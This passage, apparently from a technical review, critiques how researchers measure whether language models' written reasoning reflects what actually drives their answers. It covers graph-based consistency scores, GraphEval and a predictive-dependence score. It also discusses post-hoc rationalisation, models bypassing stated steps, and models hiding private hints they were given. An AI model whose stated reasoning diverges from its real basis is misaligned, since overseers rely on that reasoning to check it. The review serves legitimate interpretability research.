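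Explanations of correct answers agreed more, on average, than explanations of wrong ones. Datasets with higher agreement also tended to have higher early-answering scores, with one exception among the five. This is weak evidence, because each dataset supplies only one data point. The measure also does not account for how the steps connect, so the same steps in a random order would get a full score.

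### Edit distance between graphs

Da and colleagues try to include the connections by comparing reasoning graphs. As described earlier, the model lists sub-questions, answers each one and links the answers. In the resulting graph, each answer is a node and each sub-question labels an arrow. For the season question, arrows run from the question to "Australia is in the southern hemisphere" and "Canada is in the northern hemisphere". Both lead to "they are in opposite hemispheres", then to "opposite hemispheres have opposite seasons because of the tilt", and then to the answer. (The worked example in the paper's own prompt has this graph but ends with "It is summer in Canada".)

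The distance between two graphs is the cost of turning one into the other. An embedding model, BERT, first turns the text of each node and arrow into a vector, $h$. Replacing one node with another costs

$$1-\cos(h_v,h_u)$$

and deleting node $v$ from graph 1, when comparing it with graph 2, costs

$$\frac12\left[\max_{u\in V_2}\cos(h_v,h_u)+1-\frac{1}{|V_1|-1}\sum_{w\in V_1,\,w\neq v}\cos(h_v,h_w)\right]$$

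where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the nodes of the two graphs. Arrows have the same costs, based on their sub-questions. An algorithm then finds the cheapest way to pair the parts.

Suppose one explanation places Australia in the southern hemisphere and Canada in the northern, then says that the hemispheres have opposite seasons. A second places Australia near the equator and Canada in the northern hemisphere, then goes straight to the answer. Both answer "winter". With invented similarities, the costs are:

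| Part of the first explanation | Cost for the answer | Cost for the sub-question |
|---|---|---|
| Where Australia is | 1 − 0.7 = 0.30 | 0 |
| Where Canada is | 0 | 0 |
| How the seasons compare (deleted) | ½(0.6 + 1 − 0.7) = 0.45 | ½(0.5 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.50 |

The distance is 1.25. The printed formula adds up deletions from the first graph only, so swapping the graphs would give 0.30. This is probably an oversight, since according to the text, insertions count as much as deletions.

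In the first row, the two explanations contain the same sub-question with different answers, so at least one of them is probably wrong somewhere. When the sub-questions themselves differ, the model may only have taken another valid route. Da and colleagues show two such routes to "winter", one based on the months in which each season falls and the other based on which hemisphere is tilted away from the sun. A single distance between explanations does not distinguish conflicting answers from different routes.

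Embeddings largely reflect topic and wording, so replacing "Canada is in the northern hemisphere" with "Canada is in the southern hemisphere" will probably have a low cost, although the two contradict each other. The deletion cost also falls when the other graph contains nothing similar, so, oddly, an extra step adds less to the distance if it is unrelated to the other explanation. For example, if two extra steps each have an average similarity of 0.2 to the rest of their own explanation, the deletion cost is 0.85 for one that closely resembles a step in the other explanation (0.9), but only 0.50 for one that resembles nothing there (0.2).

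The formulas hardly use the connections between nodes. They compare the text of the nodes and sub-questions, but not which node an arrow starts from. Suppose the arrow to the answer starts from the claim about opposite seasons in one run and from the claim about opposite hemispheres in another. If all the wording is the same, the distance between the two runs is zero.

### The redundancy rate

The two graphs do differ on another of Da and colleagues' measures, the redundancy rate. This is the share of nodes that lie on no path from the question to the answer:

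$$r=\frac{|V_{\text{redundant}}|}{|V|}$$

The season graph has six nodes, counting the question and the answer. In the first run, every node is on a path, so the rate is 0. In the second run, the claim about opposite seasons does not lead to any other node, so the rate is 1/6, or 17%.

GPT-4o mini had a very high redundancy rate, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a fairly low one. Da and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o mini may be accurate because it searches more broadly, and that developers could shorten its reasoning. But the prompt told the model to list all the knowledge it needed before linking anything, so it may have included some redundant nodes to be careful in following that instruction. The resampling experiments also showed that a step can be off-path in the graph and still influence the answer.

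### Variance is not disagreement

Da and colleagues compute a question's uncertainty score as the variance of the distances between all pairs of explanations. They interpret a high variance as inconsistent reasoning. But variance measures how much the distances differ from each other, not how large they are. If three explanations are all 0.8 apart, the variance is zero, although no two explanations agree.

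The paper defines the variance over the whole matrix of distances. If that includes the zeros on the diagonal, where each explanation is compared with itself, the score for these three explanations rises to 0.14. The zeros affect the score less as the number of explanations grows. The table gives the score for ten explanations with and without the diagonal.

| Ten explanations | Mean distance | Variance over pairs | Variance over the whole matrix |
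|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine identical, one 0.8 away | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Two groups of five, 0.8 apart | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| All 0.8 apart | 0.80 | 0 | 0.06 |

Either way, a single outlier among ten explanations produces a higher score than complete disagreement. The mean distance would have ranked the four cases correctly.

### Correlations with early answering

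Da and colleagues judged the score by its correlation with early-answering scores, which they call the ground truth for faithfulness. They expected faithful explanations to be less uncertain, so a more negative correlation is better. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the graph score and the second for the older agreement measure. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions, and GeoQA contains geography questions that the researchers wrote.

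| Model | GSM8K | BoolQ | GeoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.35 / −0.12 | −0.03 / 0.03 | −0.22 / −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | −0.22 / −0.40 | −0.29 / −0.22 | −0.29 / −0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.43 / −0.13 | −0.24 / 0.00 | −0.11 / −0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.14 / −0.04 | −0.24 / −0.07 | −0.19 / 0.01 |
| Phi-4 | 0.12 / −0.14 | 0.01 / 0.08 | −0.03 / −0.02 |

The paper says the graph score consistently outperforms the others. It had the most negative correlation of the five methods tested in 9 of these 15 cases. Even at its strongest correlation, −0.43, the score accounts for only about 18% of the variation in early-answering scores. Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B often failed to produce a usable graph, and the paper recommends the method only for models that follow instructions well.

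These figures come from the conference version, which also changed the deletion cost. In Da and colleagues' first version, the cost of deleting a node was one minus its average similarity to the rest of its own graph, with no comparison to the other graph. All the GSM8K and BoolQ results are the same in both versions, except for Llama 3.3 70B on BoolQ, where the correlation went from −0.14 to −0.24 and two rank correlations also moved by exactly 0.10. A new cost should have changed every distance at least slightly, so it is unclear which formula produced the numbers.

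Another problem with the comparison is that agreement is the opposite of uncertainty, so the agreement measure should correlate positively with faithfulness. Da and colleagues define the measure as agreement and don't mention reversing it. If they did reverse it, its correlation of −0.40 for the distilled DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K is better than their own method's result. Otherwise, the −0.40 means that explanations agreed more on the questions where the answer depended on them less.

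That second reading is plausible, because harder questions should raise both uncertainty and early-answering scores, which leaves little reason to expect a negative correlation between them. Easy questions tend to get low early-answering scores, and a model will probably explain them in much the same way every time. On a hard question, the reasoning can go in many directions. The largest correlations in the paper are positive. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1, a score based on entailment between whole explanations, again using the variance, had correlations of 0.68 on GSM8K, 0.48 on BoolQ and 0.65 on GeoQA.

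### GraphEval

Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, replace the variance with the mean distance. Their framework, GraphEval, appeared in July 2026 and compares explanations as follows:

1. The model writes 20 explanations of three to six steps. After each step, it lists the earlier steps that this one depends on.
2. GPT-4o splits the steps into single facts and copies the listed dependencies, which become the arrows.
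3. A program pairs the facts and arrows of two graphs by the similarity of their embeddings. It charges 1 for each unpaired part and divides the total by the average number of facts. Call the result $x$.
4. The program turns $x$ into a similarity and blends it with $s$, the similarity of the two conclusions.

The distance is

$$d=1-\left[0.4\,s+0.6\,e^{-5x^2}\right]$$

For two explanations with the same conclusion, the distance is 0.03 if $x$ is 0.1, 0.43 if $x$ is 0.5, and close to 0.6 if they have almost nothing else in common. Because of the exponential, small differences, such as those that come from splitting the same sentence in two different ways, add little to the distance, while large ones add a lot.

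The program treats any fact with no arrow leading out of it as a conclusion, and averages the conclusions if there are several. This includes off-path steps, which also have no outgoing arrow. If an explanation reaches one conclusion and also mentions the tilt of the Earth's axis without using it, the tilt makes up half of the average.

The arrows are also less reliable than the facts. GPT-4o only had to copy the model's list of dependencies, but a check of 1,500 graphs, done mostly by a model judge, found that the dependencies were valid in only 74% of them. Three other extractors scored between 69% and 77%. When Revalor and colleagues rescored Llama 3.1 8B's explanations using the other extractors, the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.72 to 0.94 on two datasets, but at only 0.57 to 0.74 on StrategyQA.

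GraphEval's score for a question is

$$\frac{1}{1+\bar d}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean distance over all the pairs. Across three models and five datasets, its correlation with early-answering scores was negative in 14 of 15 cases, and it was the most negative of the five measures tested in 8. With rank correlations, the counts were 13 and 7. The table gives the correlations for three of those datasets, and for a separate test on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition.

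| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| StrategyQA | −0.21 | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| AIME 2026 | 0.04 | −0.25 | −0.54 |

Revalor and colleagues say the correlations weaken on the distilled DeepSeek-R1, the strongest model they tested, and recommend GraphEval mainly for smaller models. The AIME result doesn't fit that pattern. All three models are well behind current ones, so the method's usefulness for current models is still untested.

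The structure of the explanations seems to contribute little to these correlations. Revalor and colleagues varied the weight on the conclusion from 0 to 1 on MedQA, StrategyQA and GPQA, and none of the nine correlations moved by more than 0.05 from its value at the usual setting. They present this as evidence of stability. At a weight of 1, the score depends only on the conclusions, so the result also suggests that comparing the conclusions alone would have done about as well.

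### What the negative correlation means

GraphEval's score rises with agreement between the explanations. It is 1 when all the explanations are identical and about 0.63 when they share only a conclusion. Revalor and colleagues still call it a measure of uncertainty and count a negative correlation with faithfulness as a success.

Nothing in the appendix suggests that the researchers reversed the score before computing the correlations. The appendix describes correlating the score itself with faithfulness, and its tables contain the same negative numbers. Taken literally, these correlations mean that the more a model's explanations agreed, the less its answer depended on them. This is the opposite of the claim that disagreement is a warning of unfaithful reasoning.

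The literal reading can also explain the results, because easy questions should produce both uniform explanations and low early-answering scores. GraphEval's version of early answering strengthens this effect. Lanham and colleagues checked whether the shortened reasoning led to the model's own final answer. The formula in GraphEval's appendix instead checks whether it leads to the correct answer, so a model that answers wrongly at every point gets a perfect faithfulness score.

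In one experiment, Revalor and colleagues took questions that models had answered correctly with their most typical explanation and told the models not to use that explanation's reasoning. On GSM8K, Llama and Phi-4 then got every answer wrong, and both had a faithfulness score of 1.0. In a larger version of the experiment, faithfulness often fell when accuracy rose, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lucky guesses. But the faithfulness formula would produce much of this pattern by itself, because correct answers lower the score. This also affects the main correlations, since models tend to be right when their explanations agree.

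Accuracy can't fully explain the negative correlations, though. In another check, the researchers altered one step at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, whether or not it was correct. All nine correlations were still negative, from −0.004 to −0.32.

If the researchers did reverse the score without saying so, the correlations support their claim. The paper gives conflicting accounts of what a high score means. According to the paper, the score detects "mode collapse", in which a model keeps repeating the same flawed reasoning. Repetition makes the distances small and the score high, so a high score would have to be a warning. But in the other half of GraphEval, agreement is a reason for trust.

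### Choosing the most typical explanation

The other half selects one of the 20 explanations and returns its answer. An explanation's total similarity to the others makes up 80% of its rating, and the number of others that contain each of its facts makes up the remaining 20%. The usual alternative is a majority vote over the final answers.

Majority voting and GraphEval differ when most explanations agree on an answer but not on the reasons. One StrategyQA question is whether the mascot of Bobby Jindal's high school would eat kibble. DeepSeek answered no in 12 of its 20 explanations, variously identifying the mascot as a panther, tiger, eagle, alligator or saint. It answered yes in the other eight, mostly because the mascot is a bulldog. A majority vote gives the wrong answer, while GraphEval picks one of the bulldog explanations.

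Overall, however, the method made the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, less accurate than a majority vote did on all five datasets, with losses of 7.6 points on GSM8K and 9 on MedQA. Phi-4 had a significant loss on GSM8K and small changes in both directions elsewhere. DeepSeek matched or slightly beat the majority vote on every dataset, but none of its gains was statistically significant. On MedQA, Llama regained 10 points when Revalor and colleagues ignored the graph similarity and used only the support for individual facts. That change had mixed effects elsewhere, but the MedQA gain resembles the finding that plain support for a claim does about as well as graph centrality.

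Revalor and colleagues argue that the lost answers were mostly lucky guesses. A human reviewer and Gemini 3 Pro audited cases where either GraphEval or the majority vote was right, but not both. They judged the reasoning logically sound, which the paper calls "faithful", in 79.5% of the cases GraphEval got right and 57.6% of those the majority vote got right.

These percentages are averages over combinations of model and dataset, some of which contain very few cases. GraphEval's 100% for Llama on MedQA comes from a single question. Since Llama's accuracy fell 9 points with GraphEval on 100 questions, the majority vote must have been right on ten questions that GraphEval got wrong. The auditors found sound reasoning in 40% of the cases they checked, which would be about four of the ten. Using GraphEval here would gain one correct answer and lose ten. It would replace the lucky guesses among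 them with wrong answers instead of filtering them out.

### What disagreement can show

Disagreement between explanations is most informative when it concerns a particular claim. If six explanations place Australia in the southern hemisphere and four place it near the equator, a reader knows which fact to check. Disagreement about the reasoning steps is harder to interpret, because the model may actually have reasoned differently across runs, or it may have reached "winter" the same way each time and justified it differently.

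Agreement between repeated explanations is not evidence against post-hoc rationalisation. Da and colleagues describe a pattern in which a model, asked to name the climate of a place with less than 250 mm of precipitation a year, first generates the sub-question of what the threshold for an arid climate is. The sub-question already contains the answer, "arid", which suggests that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. If the model produced the same sub-question in all ten runs, the graphs would be nearly identical and the uncertainty score would be close to zero.

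## Comparing stated support with what the model depends on

A reasoning graph shows what each step should rest on, but it doesn't show whether the model used those premises, even if ten graphs are identical. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei test this using only one explanation. They extract its graph, hide the steps that the graph doesn't list as support, and record how the model's own predictions change.

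### Three versions of the earlier text

A step's support is a set of earlier steps, none of which could be left out, from which a reader could derive it, given the question. If several sets qualify, the extractor picks one. In the season example, steps 1, 2 and 4 support the answer. Suppose that step 3, about the tilt of the Earth's axis, is off-path.

The model then predicts each token of a step, or of the answer, once with all the earlier steps, once with only the support, and once with no earlier steps. The question and the beginning of the current step are always included. Liu and colleagues call the influence of earlier steps on these predictions "predictive dependence".

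They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same formula as in counterfactual importance, applied here to the model's predictions for the next token. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is 0 if the predictions $P$ and $Q$ are the same, and it grows as $Q$ gives less probability to the tokens that $P$ favours. Each step gets two such quantities, added up over its tokens:

$$D_1=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{all}}\,\|\,P_{\text{support}})\qquad D_2=\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{support}}\,\|\,P_{\text{none}})$$

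$D_1$ is dependence beyond the stated support and $D_2$ is dependence on it. Their sum is $D$, and the unfaithfulness score is $D_1/D$.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the answer to the season question:

| Steps the model sees | Winter | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The support (1, 2 and 4) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Then $D_1$ is 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10), or 0.024 bits. $D_2$ is 0.90 log₂(0.90/0.60) + 0.10 log₂(0.10/0.40), or 0.326 bits. The score is 0.024/0.350, so about 7% of the answer's dependence on the explanation goes beyond the stated support.

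The total of 0.35 bits differs from the divergence between the first and last rows, which is 0.48 bits. The two would match on average over many responses if the model could average over everything the hidden steps might have contained. Liu and colleagues approximate this averaging by leaving the steps out, so the model predicts from a text with gaps.

### Adding up a whole explanation

The global score uses the totals of $D_1$ and $D_2$ over all the steps and the answer. A second score measures inefficiency as the share of $D$ that belongs to off-path steps. Unlike a redundancy rate, which counts nodes, it gives more weight to off-path steps that the earlier text shaped strongly.

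Let $D$ be 0, 2, 1 and 3 bits for the four steps in the season example. Nobody needs step 1 to establish that Canada is in the northern hemisphere, and the other two steps are also general knowledge. All four steps therefore have empty supports, and $D_2$ is zero for each of them. With the answer included, the explanation divides up like this (in bits):

| | Steps 1, 2 and 4 and the answer | Step 3 (off-path) | Total |
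|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the support ($D_1$) | 5.02 | 1.00 | 6.02 |
| On the support ($D_2$) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Total | 5.35 | 1.00 | 6.35 |

The inefficiency is 1.00/6.35, or 16%. The global unfaithfulness is 6.02/6.35, or 95%, although nothing in the explanation is hidden or wrong. After writing where Australia is, a model is more likely to write where Canada is. This effect reflects a choice of what to write next, but the score counts all of it as unfaithful because the second fact doesn't follow from the first.

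The same thing happens in one of the paper's own examples. The problem gives the equation

$$f(x)+f(2x)+f(2-x)+f(x+1)=x$$

and asks for $f(0)$. The model substitutes 0, 1, 2 and −1 for $x$, then solves the problem with the first two results. Each substitution follows from the problem alone, so each has an empty support. The two unused ones account for 32.3% of $D$, which makes the inefficiency 32.3%. It follows from the definitions that the global unfaithfulness is at least as high, even though all the model did was try two more numbers after the first two.

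The procedure also compares the support for a step's result with scores that cover the whole step. Each step in the main experiments has a subgoal, some reasoning and a result. The extractor looks for the support of the result, but $D_1$ and $D_2$ cover the words of all three parts. A subgoal such as "substitute $x=2$" depends on the model's plan, which is rarely a premise. This problem affects the answer-level score much less, because an answer is only a few tokens long and usually follows from particular steps.

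Inefficiency measures how much step 3 depended on steps 1 and 2, not how much anything later depended on step 3. Step 3 caused the rise from 0.90 to 0.95, but that rise counts towards the answer's $D_1$. An irrelevant first step adds nothing to the inefficiency, because it has no earlier steps to depend on.

Still, the score moved in the expected direction when Liu and colleagues tested it on responses from Qwen3-30B, most of which contained off-path steps. On MATH, telling the model to avoid work that didn't contribute to the answer lowered inefficiency from 35.6% to 17.7%. Telling it to elaborate on its off-path steps raised inefficiency to 48.5%.

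They also deleted the off-path steps and had four models answer again from the remaining steps. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations, and the largest drop was 3.3 points. This shows that the answer usually didn't depend on those steps once the others were in place, though the model may still have needed them to write the others.

### Undisclosed answers and outlines

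To validate the unfaithfulness score, Liu and colleagues gave the model private information and told it not to reveal that it had received any. In one condition, they told it that a highly qualified expert endorsed a particular answer, the one it had originally given. In another, they gave it an outline of the subgoals from its original response. The endorsement should mainly affect the final answer, while the outline should affect the whole explanation.

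The table gives Qwen3-30B's scores in per cent. Omni-MATH-2 is a harder set of maths problems, and 2WikiMultiHopQA requires linking facts from several Wikipedia passages.

| Questions | Score | Nothing added | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Answer | 3.14 | 5.01 | 3.40 |
| MATH | Global | 17.65 | 17.24 | 18.92 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Answer | 2.93 | 6.21 | 4.04 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Global | 19.69 | 19.61 | 20.51 |
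| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Answer | 5.45 | 7.73 | 6.08 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Global | 25.97 | 24.22 | 32.84 |

The endorsed answer raised the answer-level score on all three datasets and left the global score about the same or slightly lower. The outline clearly raised the global score on 2WikiMultiHopQA. On the two maths datasets it raised the global score by about one point, and each score had a standard error of 0.35 to 0.45.

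These results are weaker evidence than they look. In an ordinary hint test, a switch to the hinted answer suggests that the hint affected the model. Here the expert endorses an answer the model had already reached on its own, so the model may have ignored the remark.

The score can also rise without any change in $D_1$. The prompt is visible in all three conditions and now contains the answer, so the model can predict the answer well without any steps. Suppose the expert's remark raises the probability of "winter" with no steps from 0.60 to 0.85, and the other two rows of the season table stay the same. $D_2$ falls from 0.326 to 0.016 bits, and the score rises from 7% to 61%. The model relies on unlisted steps as much as before, but it relies less on the listed ones. Liu and colleagues report only the ratios for this experiment, so readers can't tell whether $D_1$, $D_2$ or both changed.

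In a third condition, the expert rejected the model's original answer, and the researchers kept only the cases in which the model then changed it. For Ministral 3 8B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the answer-level score rose from 14.8% to 32.6% and the global score from 22.1% to 32.1%. This is better evidence, because the expert's remark probably affected those answers and usually didn't supply the new one. But for Qwen3-30B on MATH, the answer-level score rose only from 0.76% to 1.31%, which is within the margin of error.

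### The link to uncertainty

Across four models and three sets of questions, the answer-level score increased with the entropy of the answer (rank correlations of 0.330 to 0.796). The correlations were higher for $D_1$ alone, at 0.483 to 0.883, and only 0.04 to 0.24 for the global score.

The entropy and $D_1$ both come from the predictions the model makes for the answer after reading all the steps. When those predictions are nearly certain, a hidden step has little room to change them. A link between entropy and $D_1$ therefore doesn't by itself show that models depend more on steps outside their stated support when they are unsure. The next table extends the season example. In every row, the unlisted step multiplies the odds of "winter" by the same factor, about 2.1, and the probability with no steps is 0.60.

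| Winter, all steps | Winter, support only | Entropy with all steps (bits) | Unfaithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 7% |
| 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 44% |

The unlisted step has the same influence on the odds in every row, but the score is about a hundred times higher in the last row than in the first. At least part of the correlation therefore comes from how the score is calculated. The table probably exaggerates the effect, because $D_2$ falls steeply down the table. In the real data, the answer's $D_2$ was nearly unrelated to entropy in some cases and rose with it in others.

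Jia and colleagues found a similar problem with their attention-blocking measure, which also compares answer predictions with and without part of the context. In a model trained to repair code, the measure depended strongly on the answer's entropy, but not in a consistent direction. They concluded that entropy was distorting the measure and made their gradient measures primary.

One result suggests that the link isn't purely mathematical. The same formulas apply to the intermediate steps, but the correlation weakens with distance from the answer. On MATH, with GPT-6.1 Terra as the extractor, it was 0.65 for the answer, 0.23 for steps one arrow away, and slightly negative beyond that. This comparison is imperfect, because the entropy of a long step largely reflects wording, and steps with empty supports score 100% whenever they depend on earlier text at all. When the model wrote without a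 prescribed format, the correlation stayed positive at every distance. A better control would replace the support with the same number of randomly chosen steps. If the correlation with entropy stayed as high, it would have little to do with which steps the explanation lists as support.

### Right and wrong answers

Neither unfaithfulness score was consistently related to correctness. Liu and colleagues use Cliff's δ, which is the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, minus the chance of the reverse. For Qwen3-30B, the answer-level score tended to be higher for right answers on both maths sets (δ = −0.12 on each) and for wrong answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA (δ = 0.25). The global score had the opposite pattern, with δ values of 0.19 and 0.15 on the maths sets and −0.18 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

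Entropy itself has predicted errors better in other work. *Know What You Know* (2026) reports that wrong answers from small versions of DeepSeek-R1 tended to have higher entropy than right ones. A score can evidently correlate with entropy without predicting errors.

For Qwen3-30B, $D_2$ distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than either unfaithfulness score did. The model's wrong answers depended more on their stated support than its right answers did, with a δ of 0.25 to 0.53. The difference was much smaller in some of the other models. Question difficulty may explain it, because a model can often predict the answer to an easy question without any steps, which leaves little for the support to add. Difficulty affects early-answering scores in the same way.

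### Training on the graph

Liu and colleagues also use the graph to train models. They start from a standard method, in which a model answers each training question once and then learns from its own correct responses. Their faithfulness objective adds a small reward for being able to write each step from its support alone:

$$(1-\alpha)\log P_{\text{all}}(\text{response})+\alpha\log P_{\text{support}}(\text{response})$$

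They prove that this is approximately the standard objective with a penalty on $D_1$ when $\alpha$ is small. For efficiency, they delete the off-path steps from the responses and train on the shortened text. The joint method does both. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on MATH as percentages.

| Training | Unfaithfulness | Inefficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.26 | 13.34 | 75.7 |
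| Standard | 19.77 | 16.83 | 78.2 |
| Faithfulness objective | 19.66 | not reported | 78.5 |
| Off-path steps deleted | not reported | 10.00 | 78.2 |
| Both | 18.25 | 11.83 | 78.8 |

Deleting off-path steps clearly worked. The faithfulness objective lowered the unfaithfulness score by only 0.11 points compared with standard training, and the standard error on each score was above 0.6. By this measure, the model was still less faithful than before any training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements are modest.

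The weight $\alpha$ was only 0.001 here, but a larger weight did not help. At the highest learning rate tested, raising $\alpha$ from 0.0005 to 0.005 raised the score from 19.41% to 20.45%, above the 19.69% for standard training at that rate. The joint method did best at the lowest learning rate, where it reached 16.92%, slightly below the untrained model. With the larger Qwen3-30B, the faithfulness objective lowered the score from 19.35% to 18.90%, a change also within the margin of error.

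Even a large drop in $D_1$ would be hard to interpret. The objective trains the model to write from incomplete text, which should bring its support-only predictions closer to its normal ones. $D_1$ would then fall even if the model still depended on the same steps as before whenever all of them were visible.

A training method that uses no graph had a clearer effect on the model's visible reasoning. During reinforcement learning, only the tokens in the chain of thought directly affect the weight updates. Jia and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints, then tested the model with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as an ordinarily trained model, but when it did, its reasoning reflected the hint, at least implicitly, about 90% of the time. With ordinary training, such signs became rarer as training went on.

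### Changing the extractor or the format

To see how much all these scores depend on the graph, Liu and colleagues had three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, draw graphs for the same MATH responses. The models largely agreed on the arrows, with an average F1 of 0.92 to 0.95 for each pair. The global unfaithfulness score averaged 19.2%, 19.8% and 20.9% on their graphs, in the same order, and the answer-level score stayed between 2.7% and 2.8%.

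That is reassuring for the answer-level score, but the choice of extractor changes the global score more than the outline did on MATH. With GPT-6.1 Terra, the endorsed answer still raised the answer-level score on MATH, from 2.82% to 4.84%. The outline raised the global score only from 19.67% to 19.84%, so most of the outline's effect disappeared. The much larger effect on 2WikiMultiHopQA might well remain, but the check covered only MATH.

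Agreement between the extractors also doesn't show that their graphs are right. The extractors used the same instructions, including the rules about minimal support and shared topics, and nobody compared their graphs with graphs drawn by people.

The format of the explanation matters more than the extractor. When Qwen3-30B wrote its reasoning in free form and DeepSeek V4 Pro divided the text into steps afterwards, the answer-level score on MATH was 9.2% instead of about 3%, and the global score was 27.8%. The endorsed answer still doubled the answer-level score, to 18.5%. The direction of that effect is fairly robust, but the percentages depend heavily on the set-up.

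### Unlisted text and rationalisation

$D_1$ measures reliance on unlisted parts of the written explanation. A high score is not evidence of post-hoc reasoning, which Cox and colleagues define as reasoning that comes after the model has determined its answer. A model that uses an unlisted step may still be working out the answer as it writes.

The content of the unlisted step matters. If a chain begins "It's obviously winter there" and then goes through the hemispheres, the graph may list only the hemispheres as support while the model copies its answer from the first line. That would be a good reason to suspect rationalisation. If the unlisted step is the remark about the Earth's tilt, relevant background has probably just made the model a little more confident. A repeated fact can have the same effect, because a minimal support includes only one of the two copies. A high $D_1$ does not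 distinguish these cases, so someone would have to read the steps behind it.

In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) show a simpler case in which a model reaches its answer without using the step it states. They trained small models on arithmetic problems with one intermediate step. Numbers wrap around at 97, so 2 × 9 − 19 becomes 18 − 19 and then 96. In some training examples, they replaced numbers in the question or the intermediate step with random ones.

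When the intermediate step had little noise, the models learned to compute the answer from it, and changing that step changed the answer. When the noise passed a threshold, they learned to ignore the step and compute the answer from the original expression. This was a reasonable response to unreliable steps, but the written step no longer explained the answer.

During training, the models went through a phase of using both sources. The entropy of their answers rose during this phase and fell again once they ignored the step altogether. Conflict between two sources could therefore explain some of the link between unfaithfulness and uncertainty. But the models were least faithful after that phase, when they were less uncertain. The score from *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* would also miss this kind of bypass, because the original expression is part of the question, which stays visible in all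 three conditions.

How a language model's reasoning relates to its answer may depend on how strong its initial beliefs are. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more common on questions where those beliefs were weak. It also reports that answers that stayed the same with and without reasoning, the usual sign of post-hoc reasoning, occurred mostly where the beliefs were strong.

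The size of $D$ for the answer would be more useful for detecting post-hoc reasoning than how $D$ divides between $D_1$ and $D_2$. If a model can already predict "winter" from the question alone, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are both close to zero, and their ratio could be anything. A small $D$ would show that the model hardly needed the explanation to predict the answer, though, as with early answering, this may only be because the question was easy.
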